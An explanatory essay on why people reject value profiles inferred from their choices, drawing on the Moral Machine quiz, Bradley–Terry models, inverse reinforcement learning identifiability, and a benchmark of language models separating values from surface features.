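# When people reject the values inferred from their own choices

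## What it means to reject an inferred value profile

The Moral Machine is an online quiz about self-driving cars that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened to the public in 2016. Each question shows a car with failed brakes and two outcomes, one if the car stays in its lane and one if it swerves. At least one person or pet dies in either case, and the user clicks on the outcome they find more acceptable. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories. They wanted to know how the public would like cars to settle these cases. After 13 questions, the site also showed each visitor a summary of what they apparently valued, and some visitors said it was wrong.

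Their complaint raises a general problem in preference learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. People's choices are evidence about their values, and so is what they say their values are. When the two conflict, it isn't obvious which to trust.

Awad and colleagues describe in their supplement how the 13 questions are generated. Two questions address each of six dimensions: species (humans or pets), social value, gender, age, fitness, and the number of lives. The remaining question is random. In a gender question, the site puts one to five female characters on one side and their exact male counterparts on the other, so that a female athlete faces a male athlete. But the site also varies which group dies if the car swerves, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and what the crossing signals show. A gender question may therefore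 set three women crossing on red against three men crossing on green, and a user who saves the men might have considered only the signals.

The results page then places the user on nine sliders, one for each of the six dimensions and three extra factors, and compares the user with everyone else. The design works well for the whole population because the traffic lights even out between men and women over millions of random scenarios. But a single user has answered only two questions about gender, which is too few for the lights or any other factor to even out.

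In the blog post *What kind of monster am I?*, thinkybeast applied four rules, fixed in advance, in this order: animals do not count as humans, save the passengers, follow the traffic rules, do not swerve. None of these rules depends on who the people are, but the first results page still showed a preference for younger and fitter people. On the second run, under the same rules, the young and the fit appeared dispensable. Over about half a dozen sessions, the results indicated biases against criminals, athletic people, women, men, large people, babies and the elderly.

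The other case comes from *MIT Machine Morality* (2016), a discussion thread on a web forum. One user had put "literally no value into gender or social status", but the test scored them at the maximum for protecting women and for protecting high-status people. The user argued that nobody should try to get nine uncorrelated factors out of 13 binary choices, though they allowed that they might just be an outlier. The thread also contains a retort: "Just because you don't like the results, doesn't make it a bad test."

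Both accounts are anecdotes from people who presumably posted because the results surprised them. Neither published their answers, and nobody checked that they had followed the rules they describe. *The Moral Machine* (2016), a thread on the community site MetaFilter, contains several similar complaints with the same weakness. Systematic data do exist, including slider corrections from 585,531 users that Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) discuss in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Of the two anecdotes, the blogger's is the better evidence. If the first result had reflected a real preference for the young, the second run should have shown the same preference, but it showed the reverse. The forum user reports only one result, so they may have favoured women without noticing.

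### How a model turns choices into values

The quiz uses forced choices, so the user must pick one of two options in each question and can't answer "both equally" or "neither". The options differ on attributes, such as a victim's age or, when people compare chatbot answers, an answer's length. A preference-learning model gives each attribute a weight, a number for how strongly it influences the person's choices. A person's value profile is their set of weights, or a list of named traits that stands in for it. People endorse a trait when they say it describes them and reject it when they say it doesn't.

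The standard way to get from choices to weights is the Bradley–Terry model. It multiplies each attribute of an option by its weight and adds up the results to give the option a total, U. The chance that the person picks option A over option B then rises with A's lead:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

If the totals are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. To fit the model, a program searches for the weights that make the observed choices as likely as possible. Developers train chatbots with the same formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. People pick the better of two answers, and a "reward model" learns to give the picked answers higher scores. An attribute gains weight by appearing in the chosen options, whether or not the person was thinking about it.

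In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied this formula to individual Moral Machine users. They described the quiz's characters by features such as "female", "old" and "doctor", and called a person's weights on these features "moral principles". If a respondent saves a female doctor rather than a man, Kim and colleagues attribute the choice partly to how much the respondent values doctors and partly to how much the respondent values women. That may be right, but the respondent may also have been saving whoever was in the car.

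To test the model, the researchers fitted it to each person's first eight judgments and checked its predictions on the other five. Eight yes-or-no answers are too few to determine some eighteen weights, so the model also uses other people's answers. The researchers assumed that a person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country, and that weights correlated across the group are correlated in the same way for its members. If people who spare infants also tend to spare pregnant women, one answer sparing an infant raises the estimates of both weights. Predictions improved as the researchers added more respondents. But a trait in someone's profile may come largely from other people's choices, and a person who rejects such a trait is not contradicting their own.

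Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the idea from single choices to sequences of actions, and infers the goals, or "reward function", that would explain what someone does. If a driver takes the long way home every evening, an IRL system might infer that the driver dislikes motorways, when the driver only wanted to pass the bakery.

### Five explanations of a rejection

If someone reads their profile and says that one of the traits is not theirs, there are at least five possible explanations.

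1. The model credited the wrong attribute. The user saved the pedestrians who had a green light, and most of them happened to be women.
2. The person's real view had no answer button. The user would have tossed a coin, and the quiz offers no coin.
3. The choice was noise, or a bias the person does not endorse. The user clicked in a hurry, or felt a pull towards the slim jogger that they think no car should act on.
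4. The trait's label means something else to the person. The user saved pregnant women, and the slider calls this a preference for higher social value.
5. The profile is right and the person's self-account is wrong. The user sincerely believes that gender played no part, yet picks the woman whenever nothing else separates the two sides.

When options differ in many ways at once, it is easy to attribute a choice to the wrong difference. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People will guess that the student liked the small classes, and won't consider that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause. The same error can occur when people choose between chatbot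 responses. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined such choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most, and found that general quality still drove most of them. Anyone who infers a value profile from this data will attribute to someone's politics or culture what was really a preference for the more helpful answer.

A quiz can also distort a person's profile by omitting the answer they would have given. The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that people who must choose will "latch onto whatever features are presented", and that the quiz often presents little except fitness, profession or homelessness. On this view, the format partly creates the preferences it records. In *Life and death decisions* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating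 everyone equally, and many took it. This explanation has limits, though. Someone who is truly indifferent and picks at random will lean one way by luck in a short quiz, but not in a long one. If the lean persists, the forced choice has revealed a tie-breaker, and the question is then whether a tie-breaker counts as a value.

Such choices are noisier when they are harder. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divide people, participants departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. On easy pairs in the larger of the two studies (82 people), they gave the same answer roughly 99% of the time or more. That study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than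 2% of cases, so most of the inconsistent answers were not misclicks. People meant the answer they gave, even when it differed from their answer on another day. A profile built from one sitting may therefore contain a trait that its owner would sincerely disown the following week.

A trait's label can itself lead people to reject the trait, as the Moral Machine's "social value" dimension shows. The site's high group includes executives, doctors and pregnant women, while its low group includes homeless people and criminals. Awad and colleagues noted that they meant perceived social value and endorsed no ranking of people, and they kept only executives and homeless people for their main analysis. Visitors who saw their results on a slider did not have that analysis. Jaques asks why any businessperson should outrank every teacher, and a user who thinks the same way will reject the trait even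 if the weights underneath describe their choices exactly. People also interpret ordinary value words differently. *Whose Values?* (2025) found low agreement between people about which values a social media post expresses, so someone who rejects "tradition" or "achievement" may be rejecting a particular reading of the word.

The remaining possibility is that the person is wrong about themselves. This is the hardest to establish, because people who are mistaken about themselves and people whose profile is inaccurate object in the same words. It is also easy to confuse with a bias the person does not endorse, since in both cases gender did influence the choices. When shown the pattern, a person who disowns the bias says "yes, I did that, and I shouldn't have", while a person who is wrong about themselves denies that it happened. Whether the disowned bias belongs in the profile depends on what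 the profile is for, which is disputed. It belongs there if a value is whatever influences a person's choices, but not if a value is what the person would stand by on reflection. Under the second definition,不even a perfect record of behaviour is not enough to identify someone's values.

### What is at stake when a system acts on the profile

A wrong slider on a quiz is merely irritating, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used such data to build a system that decides new dilemmas. They took 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people and learned a preference model for each person, using a method closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. They then merged these into a single summary model and used it to work out which option the voters would choose. Their outline of the method suggests collecting a few dozen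 comparisons per voter, but the dataset averages only about 14.

Pooling helps with some errors. If chance makes one user appear to favour women and another appear to favour men, the two errors roughly cancel, and Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that individual moral mistakes will also cancel in the aggregate. But pooling doesn't remove errors that people share. The lack of an equal-treatment button pushes everyone with the same tie-breaker in the same direction. A shared prejudice has the same effect, and the sum of a million such votes looks like a public mandate. Researchers still use the data in this way. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry weights on 24 features to each of 137 countries and treats every country as a voter on possible policies.

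When a system acts for one person, errors can't cancel out across a crowd, and the right response to "that's not me" depends on why the person said it. If the model gave weight to the wrong attribute, the system should move that weight to the right one, for example from women to green lights. If only the label was wrong, it should change the label and keep all the weights the same. If the person's answers were noisy, it should ask again, and if the answer they wanted wasn't available, it should add that option. If the person disowns a bias that does affect their choices, the system might keep the weight for predicting what they will do and drop it when deciding for them. And if the person is mistaken about themselves, a system that accepts the correction will predict their choices less accurately than before.

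Most people never object to an inferred value profile because, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, the people who use such models usually cannot inspect what the models have inferred, let alone contest it. Accurate predictions are a poor substitute for inspection. If the women in the scenarios mostly cross on green, a profile based on favouring women will predict a person's choices nearly as well as one based on favouring people who cross legally. The two profiles would predict different choices if the women crossed on red.

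## Theory of what choices can and cannot reveal

More questions would settle some of these disputes, but others would remain even if we had a complete record of the person's choices. Small invented examples show the difference most clearly, because we know the invented person's values and can check the model against them.

### Two attributes that always go together

Suppose that in every question of a quiz, the women cross on green and the men cross on red. Gender and signal are then confounded, meaning that they vary together, so we cannot tell from the choices which one mattered. Suppose also that a user cares about the signal but not about gender, with Bradley–Terry weights of 2 on crossing legally and 0 on being female.

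The variable $d_1$ compares the two groups on legality, and $d_2$ compares them on being female. Each is 1 if only group A has the attribute and −1 if only group B has it. If the user's weights on these attributes are $w_1$ and $w_2$, group A's total lead over group B is $w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$.

In this quiz $d_1$ and $d_2$ are always equal, so we can call both of them $d$, and the total lead simplifies to $(w_1 + w_2)d$. The prediction now depends only on the sum of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 2 predict that the user will save the women 88% of the time, and more answers to the same quiz, however many, would not favour one pair over another.

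A program still has to output one pair. Most fitting programs add a penalty on large weights, because otherwise they tend to fit a handful of answers with enormous weights. The standard penalty, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use in their own preference model, grows with the sum of the squared weights. The squares of 2 and 0 add up to 4, while the squares of 1 and 1 add up to 2. An even split has the smallest penalty for any given total, so the program outputs two equal weights, each slightly below 1 because the penalty also shrinks the total. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights would be no better, because it is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, and the output would then depend on arbitrary details of the software.

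| Weight on legality | Weight on being female | Saves women on green over men on red | Saves men on green over women on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 0 (true) | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | −3 | 88% | over 99% |

The user now reads that they moderately favour both law-abiding pedestrians and women. They correctly reject the preference for women, and they would also be right to say that their preference for law-abiding pedestrians is stronger than reported.

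Testing a profile on held-out choices, which were not used to fit it, would miss the error if those choices came from the same quiz. Telling the rows of the table apart requires a separating question, in which the two attributes point to different options. For example, when choosing between women on red and men on green, the user saves the men 88% of the time, but the program's profile predicts 50%.

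Perfect confounding is rare in real data, but near-perfect confounding is almost as harmful. The ordinary questions help estimate only the sum of the two weights, while the separating questions are needed to estimate the difference. If 5 questions in 100 are separating, the margin of error on the difference is more than four times the margin on the sum. A profile that divided the sum equally between the two weights would still predict about 86% of the choices correctly, against 88% for the true weights, and that gap is too small to notice in one person's data.

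With enough attributes, some confounding is unavoidable. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to turn each option into a list of 4,096 numbers. A hundred choices can constrain at most a hundred combinations of the corresponding weights, leaving at least 3,996 unconstrained. The researchers therefore confine the weights to ten or fifteen named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. They assume that a fairly small set of factors drives most everyday choices, which is plausible but not inferred from the data.

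### Two questions about one person

The Moral Machine avoids systematic confounding by randomising the lanes and signals, but in a short quiz randomisation produces chance patterns. A visitor might decide every question by lanes and signals, ignoring who the people are. The site asks this visitor two questions each about gender, age, fitness and social value. If each slider on the results page counts only the two questions that target it, and the site puts each kind of person on each side equally often, the gender slider depends on two answers that are each as likely to favour men as women.

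Two tosses come out the same way half the time, so each slider has a probability of 1/2 of landing at an extreme, either "always saves women" or "always saves men". The probability that all four avoid the extremes is $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. The other 15 visitors in 16, or about 94%, will see at least one extreme preference they don't have. The average across all visitors is two.

The share of visitors with at least one extreme depends on how many relevant questions each slider draws on. It would fall to 68% with three questions instead of the assumed two, and to 41% with four. But an odd number of answers cannot balance, so with three questions every slider would lean one way or the other.

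The same arithmetic fits what the blogger thinkybeast reported after several sessions under fixed rules. If one session puts an identity-blind visitor at an extreme, the next will put them at the opposite extreme a quarter of the time.

It also gives a rough idea of how much an extreme slider should count against a visitor's denial. Suppose that one visitor in ten always saves the women and the other nine ignore gender. Everyone in the first group lands at the female extreme, and so does a quarter of the second. Only 31% of the visitors at that extreme favour women, and the other 69% would be right to deny it. Real visitors don't divide so neatly, and weaker preferences are even harder to detect. A researcher would need about 200 questions on gender alone to tell someone who saves women 60% of the time from someone who ignores gender, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching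 a real lean.

### Why averages are reliable when individual profiles are not

Awad and colleagues drew firm conclusions about the public from the same answers. Their method was conjoint analysis, in which researchers show people options that differ on several attributes at once and set each attribute at random. The quantity they estimated is called the average marginal component effect. For gender, it is

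$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{female}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{male})$$

averaged over everything else in the scenarios. The signals even out over millions of questions, so they drop out of the difference.

The standard error of $\Delta$ (its typical distance from the truth) shrinks as the number of questions grows. When the true effect is small, it is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ questions. This gives 0.0007 for two million questions and 0.7 for two, when $\Delta$ itself can only range from −1 to 1. For users as a group, Awad and colleagues reported a precise age effect of 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008, which means that the younger group was spared in about three-quarters of the age questions.

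Random assignment was not quite enough to separate the effects of different attributes, even in the crowd's pooled answers. In the Moral Machine, only pedestrians can have a crossing signal, so a simple comparison of passengers with pedestrians would mix the effect of being a passenger with the effect of the signal. Awad and colleagues therefore compared the two groups only in questions without signals. They had millions of answers and could set the rest aside, but a single user's 13 answers may include very few questions without signals.

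An average also reveals little about how preferences are distributed. An effect of 0.49 would result if everyone spared the young about three times in four, or if about three people in four always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. The average can even favour the opposite side from most people. Suppose that 40% of people always save women and the other 60% slightly prefer men, each with an effect of −0.1. The average effect is then 0.34 in favour of women, although most people prefer men.

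Political scientists use conjoint experiments to study voters, and they have argued about what the results reveal. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) argue in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the average effect can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even when every participant is rational. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the measure as a meaningful way to aggregate individual preferences. The two positions are compatible if aggregating preferences means accounting for how strongly people hold them as well as how many people hold them. Neither position justifies telling a particular voter what they want.

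Splitting the sample by age or party doesn't help much. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* (Zhirkov 2022) points out that subgroup averages still hide the variation between people, which only individual-level estimates would show. Those estimates require a different design, in which each person rates many options instead of making forced choices, and each attribute has few values.

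More optimistically, a model from Caughey and co-authors recovered the true values in simulations with 200 people and only ten tasks each. But it places each person on a shared scale, somewhat like a left-right spectrum, and uses everyone's answers to estimate how the attributes relate to it. Ten answers may be enough to locate a person on such a scale. If someone's combination of views doesn't fit it, though, the model cannot indicate this, and that person will have good reason to reject the result.

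### One route, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) faces the same difficulty with sequences of actions. In one of the field's founding papers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning the person makes no mistakes, and still found that a large set of reward functions fit it.

The driver who takes the long way home is a convenient example. Say that the back road takes 30 minutes and passes a bakery, while the motorway takes 20. Let $b$ be the reward from passing the bakery, $m$ the reward from being on the motorway (negative for someone who hates motorways), and $c$ the cost of a minute's driving. If the driver is rational and takes the back road, then

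$$b - 30c \ge m - 20c, \quad \text{or} \quad b - m \ge 10c$$

This is one inequality with three unknowns, and very different drivers satisfy it:

- A driver who loves the bakery: $b = 15$, $m = 0$, $c = 1$.
- A driver who hates motorways: $b = 0$, $m = -15$, $c = 1$.
- A driver who enjoys driving: $b = 0$, $m = 0$, $c = -1$.
- A driver who cares about nothing: all three are zero.

The general case has the same structure. Behaviour is optimal if, in every situation, the action the person takes leads to at least as good a future as any alternative would. When rewards depend only on the situation the person is in, as they do in the derivation by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, the condition for each situation $s$ and each alternative action $a$ is

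$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\, V(s') \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the person takes, $P$ is the chance that an action leads to the next situation $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the person can expect from there on. Every alternative they passed up adds an inequality. These inequalities rule out some reward functions but don't single one out. Multiplying a solution by ten gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions together. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities because it makes every behaviour optimal, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

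Ng and Russell suggested choosing among the solutions by picking the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. This rule excludes the zero reward and makes the problem easy to compute, but it isn't evidence about the person. If each number in the driving example can range from −15 to 15, the rule selects $b = 15$, $m = -15$ and $c = -15$. Those values imply that the driver loves the bakery, hates the motorway and enjoys every minute of driving.

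Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and better data can resolve much of the rest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that separates these two kinds. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version a system infers. The ambiguity between the bakery and the motorway does matter, but an observer can resolve it by watching the driver under different conditions, which act as separating questions for sequences of actions. If the bakery closes for a week and the driver switches to the motorway, the bakery was part of the reason for the old route.

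Imperfect choices can also help, if they are imperfect in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. They offer a solution for people who choose with a specific kind of randomness, taking better actions more often. Under that assumption, how often a person picks each option shows how much better one is than the other. If a driver takes the back road on 88% of days, then $b - m - 10c = 2$, an equation that replaces the earlier inequality. Two more equations, one from a week when the bakery is closed and another from a week when roadworks make both routes equally slow, would determine $b$, $m$ and $c$.

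### Goals and errors

All of this relies on knowing how the person gets from goals to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption, and the problem became much worse. They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the result, the behaviour $\pi$:

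$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation has nothing left to learn from watching. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

Their poker example shows how two ordinary explanations can fit the same act. Alice is playing Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and have judged from his manner that he had the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both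 lead her to call. If Bob turns out to be bluffing, Alice got what she wanted if she was after the money, but made a mistake if she wanted him to win.

The same goes for a Moral Machine user who keeps saving the slim jogger. They may value fitness and act on it. They may be indifferent to fitness but drawn to slim people, which they regard as a bias. In principle, they may even want to save the unfit but reliably do the opposite. Users of all three kinds would give the same answers to every question the site could ask, including separating questions.

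The third reading is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that we can't rule out such readings by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Some of the shortest programs generate silly explanations, such as that a person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only goal is to do whatever they in fact do. And if a sensible pair $(p, R)$ fits, the pair with both parts reversed also fits and is about equally simple. The reversed pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything and gets everything backwards when acting on those wants.

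A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to include a lot of detail about human error. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people are willing to pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how much stronger the effect is and for whom.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that silly explanations are among the simplest, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex, and support this with informal arguments. They accept that people work out what others want all the time and often agree, which a critic might raise as an objection. Since behaviour alone can't produce this agreement, they conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these "normative assumptions",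 and think that a learning system will need some of its own. With the right ones, ordinary observation becomes informative again. For example, most people could tell whether Alice was after love or money by seeing how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand.

The result limits which of the five explanations of a rejection can be tested by collecting more choices. Well-designed choices can show whether a model credited the wrong attribute, but not whether an attribute that does influence the choices is a value or a bias.

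### Wrong assumptions about the person

A system that infers a person's goals from their choices has to assume how the two are related. Statisticians call its model misspecified if those assumptions are false. Skalse and Abate write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all the standard models in the field are misspecified, because the real relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any of them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that a model whose assumptions are only slightly false can still infer a reward function that is far from the person's actual goals, though this result doesn't establish how often such errors occur.

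In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans list several ways a model can misjudge a person's values, beginning with being wrong about which options the person had. If the model includes an option the person did not have, it will infer that they dislike it. Someone who never buys fresh fish may live in a town where nobody sells it. It can also be unclear what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. Labeling the punch as an action assumes that reflexes express values, and no amount of video can correct that assumption, because video doesn't show what went on in the pilot's head.

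Beliefs cause a similar problem. If someone walks to a café, finds it closed and walks home, a model that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk. People correct for this kind of ignorance without noticing, and a model can correct for it too if it treats beliefs as unknown, alongside values. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* takes this approach to people's beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. For example, a driver who skids off an icy road may have wanted to stay on it but misjudged the grip. However, the model must then estimate both beliefs and values from the same behaviour.

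Values are even harder to infer from plans, because a plan's purpose may lie outside the data. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could reach 100%, but a few small errors about the details would push it below 99%, and anyone who compared the two on accuracy would keep the wrong one.

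More data can also make a mis-specified model more confident in its mistake. In another example from the same paper, a person has nine days to finish a tedious paper, and handing it in early is slightly better. A rational person would write it on the first day or never, so a model that assumes rationality with some random noise treats each day of delay as evidence that the person doesn't care. After six days, it puts the probability of this close to 1. When the person then writes the paper on the last possible day, the model attributes the whole episode to noise, and its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began. A model that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

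Finally, a model can be wrong because it lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the model has no attribute for the signal in the quiz where women always cross on green. It then assigns the entire weight of 2 to being female. When women cross on red, it predicts that the user will save them 88% of the time, but the true figure is 12%. Balancing the quiz so that women cross on green and red equally often removes this error, but the weight on being female falls to zero, and a user who follows a clear rule appears to be choosing at random.

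A profile built from any short list of attributes may omit a person's actual reason for a choice. The named dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted account for about 14–17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% among chatbot responses. Much of the remainder is probably phrasing and other detail that nobody chooses by, but it could also include the person's reason.

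### Building the errors into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to avoid such mistakes by modelling specific human weaknesses. Their agents may hold false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, valuing a reward delayed by $d$ at $1/(1 + kd)$ of its full value, where a higher $k$ means a more impatient agent. Such an agent can prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

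These agents move around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. One agent takes the shortest path towards the café, passes a doughnut store on the way and goes in. If it had wanted doughnuts from the start, it would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it had stuck to a plan to reach the café, it would have kept walking. The model infers that the agent either chooses very erratically or prefers the café and gave in to temptation. A second agent takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts, as someone who knows their own weakness might. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, the model also allows for the possibility that the agent wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

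In another test, the agent made three trips and chose doughnuts on two of them. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the researchers' prior assumption about how likely erratic behaviour was. Still, the result favours the opposite conclusion from the simpler model, so someone who usually eats doughnuts could truthfully deny preferring them.

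Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café, then asked them to rate possible explanations of the first two routes. Participants rated giving in to temptation highest for the first route and avoiding temptation highest for the second. So the model's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other. The experiment couldn't establish whether those assumptions are correct, because the agents were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences.

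### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, see the same difficulty in most software that learns from human behaviour. Such software predicts what people do, but its makers usually want to know what people like or what an expert really thinks. They call this an inversion problem because the makers have to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew can turn echoes into distances only because they know from physics how sound travels through water, however many echoes they record. They think software makers likewise need psychology to interpret clicks, and that collecting more clicks will not remove that need.

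Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner loves Doritos and has controlled the habit by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders larger bags and then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. If the pantry displayed a profile that said "values Doritos highly", the owner might well reject it, even though it matches what they eat.

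Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it helps to observe several kinds of behaviour that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end or writing a comment. When the quick behaviours suggest different preferences from the slower ones, there is reason to doubt that the quick ones show what the person wants.

They illustrate this with an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. The news feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers allowed for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts by friends from their own group and the other group about equally.

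The survey alone would prove little, since few people admit to preferring their own race. But Facebook's friend suggestions, which learn from more deliberate choices, did not show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of a recommender system. Together, the evidence makes a good case that the bias comes from quick, automatic behaviour. It doesn't establish that slower choices reveal what people truly want. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this by defining preferences as "what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously". In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, and a fairly reasonable one.

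Even with this assumption, the data are not enough. The slowest behaviour on record may still be partly automatic, and estimating what a fully deliberate person would do requires a mathematical theory of automatic behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such theories mostly don't exist yet. In the meantime, they recommend surveying a small group of people about what they want and applying the lessons to others who resemble them. If 50-year-old pantry owners regret their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently. That improves the average recommendation, but it brings back the earlier problem with pooled data, because a 50-year-old with no regrets is treated as if they had them.

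Asking each person directly would avoid this. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out that people make mistakes and also want different things, so a system that simply follows their choices repeats the mistakes, while one that steers everyone the same way ignores the differences. They propose using algorithms as thought partners that help people work out what they would stand by on reflection. In such an exchange, "that's not me" would be valuable evidence, since it comes from the person concerned and usually takes more thought than a click.

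But saying "that's not me" is also an action, and a person's goals and errors can shape it like any other. The speaker may be reporting a fact, may want to seem fair, or may not know. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't take people's assessments of their own rationality at face value. They note that something as trivial as the order of questions can change how people describe their values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

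## Tests in which the true preference is known

When a real person rejects a profile, either the profile or the person may be wrong. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by inventing a person and deciding what that person wants. They generate choices that follow from that preference and check whether a learning system recovers it. They can then count misattributions, where the system attributes a choice to something that didn't cause it, without asking anyone.

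### Values and surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to language models. An imaginary user chooses between AI assistants that differ in a value, such as honesty or avoiding harm, and in a surface feature, such as formal or informal address, which the researchers call a shallow preference. In every example the model sees, the user's preferred value comes with the same surface feature. The test question then swaps the features, and the model has to predict what the user will choose.

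In one case, the user is choosing a legal assistant. Each time, they pick one that tries to avoid harm and sends frequent updates over one that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The test question then pairs an assistant that avoids harm but reports only when necessary with one that corrects mistakes and sends frequent updates. If the model attributes the earlier choices to the value of avoiding harm, it will predict the first assistant. If it attributes them to the frequent updates, it will predict the second.

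As in the quiz where women always cross on green, the examples constrain only the sum of the two weights, but the answer to the separating question used as the test depends on their difference.

The values were six moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values, such as tradition and security, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. GPT-4o proposed the surface features, and crowdworkers rated them. The researchers kept 20 that people generally saw as shallow, favouring those where neither option seemed better than the other. They built 400 combinations of values, features and settings such as healthcare, finance and law. For each combination, the model received five examples (four, according to the results section), 20 or 40, followed by one of ten test questions. This made 12,000 questions for each of the nine models, which gave 104,725 usable answers in total.

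The nine models followed the value 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Every model was below chance, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Extra examples made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every example had the same confounding. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 20 or 40.

The researchers also tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The other told it to base its prediction on the user's underlying values, even when they conflicted with shallow preferences.

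| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
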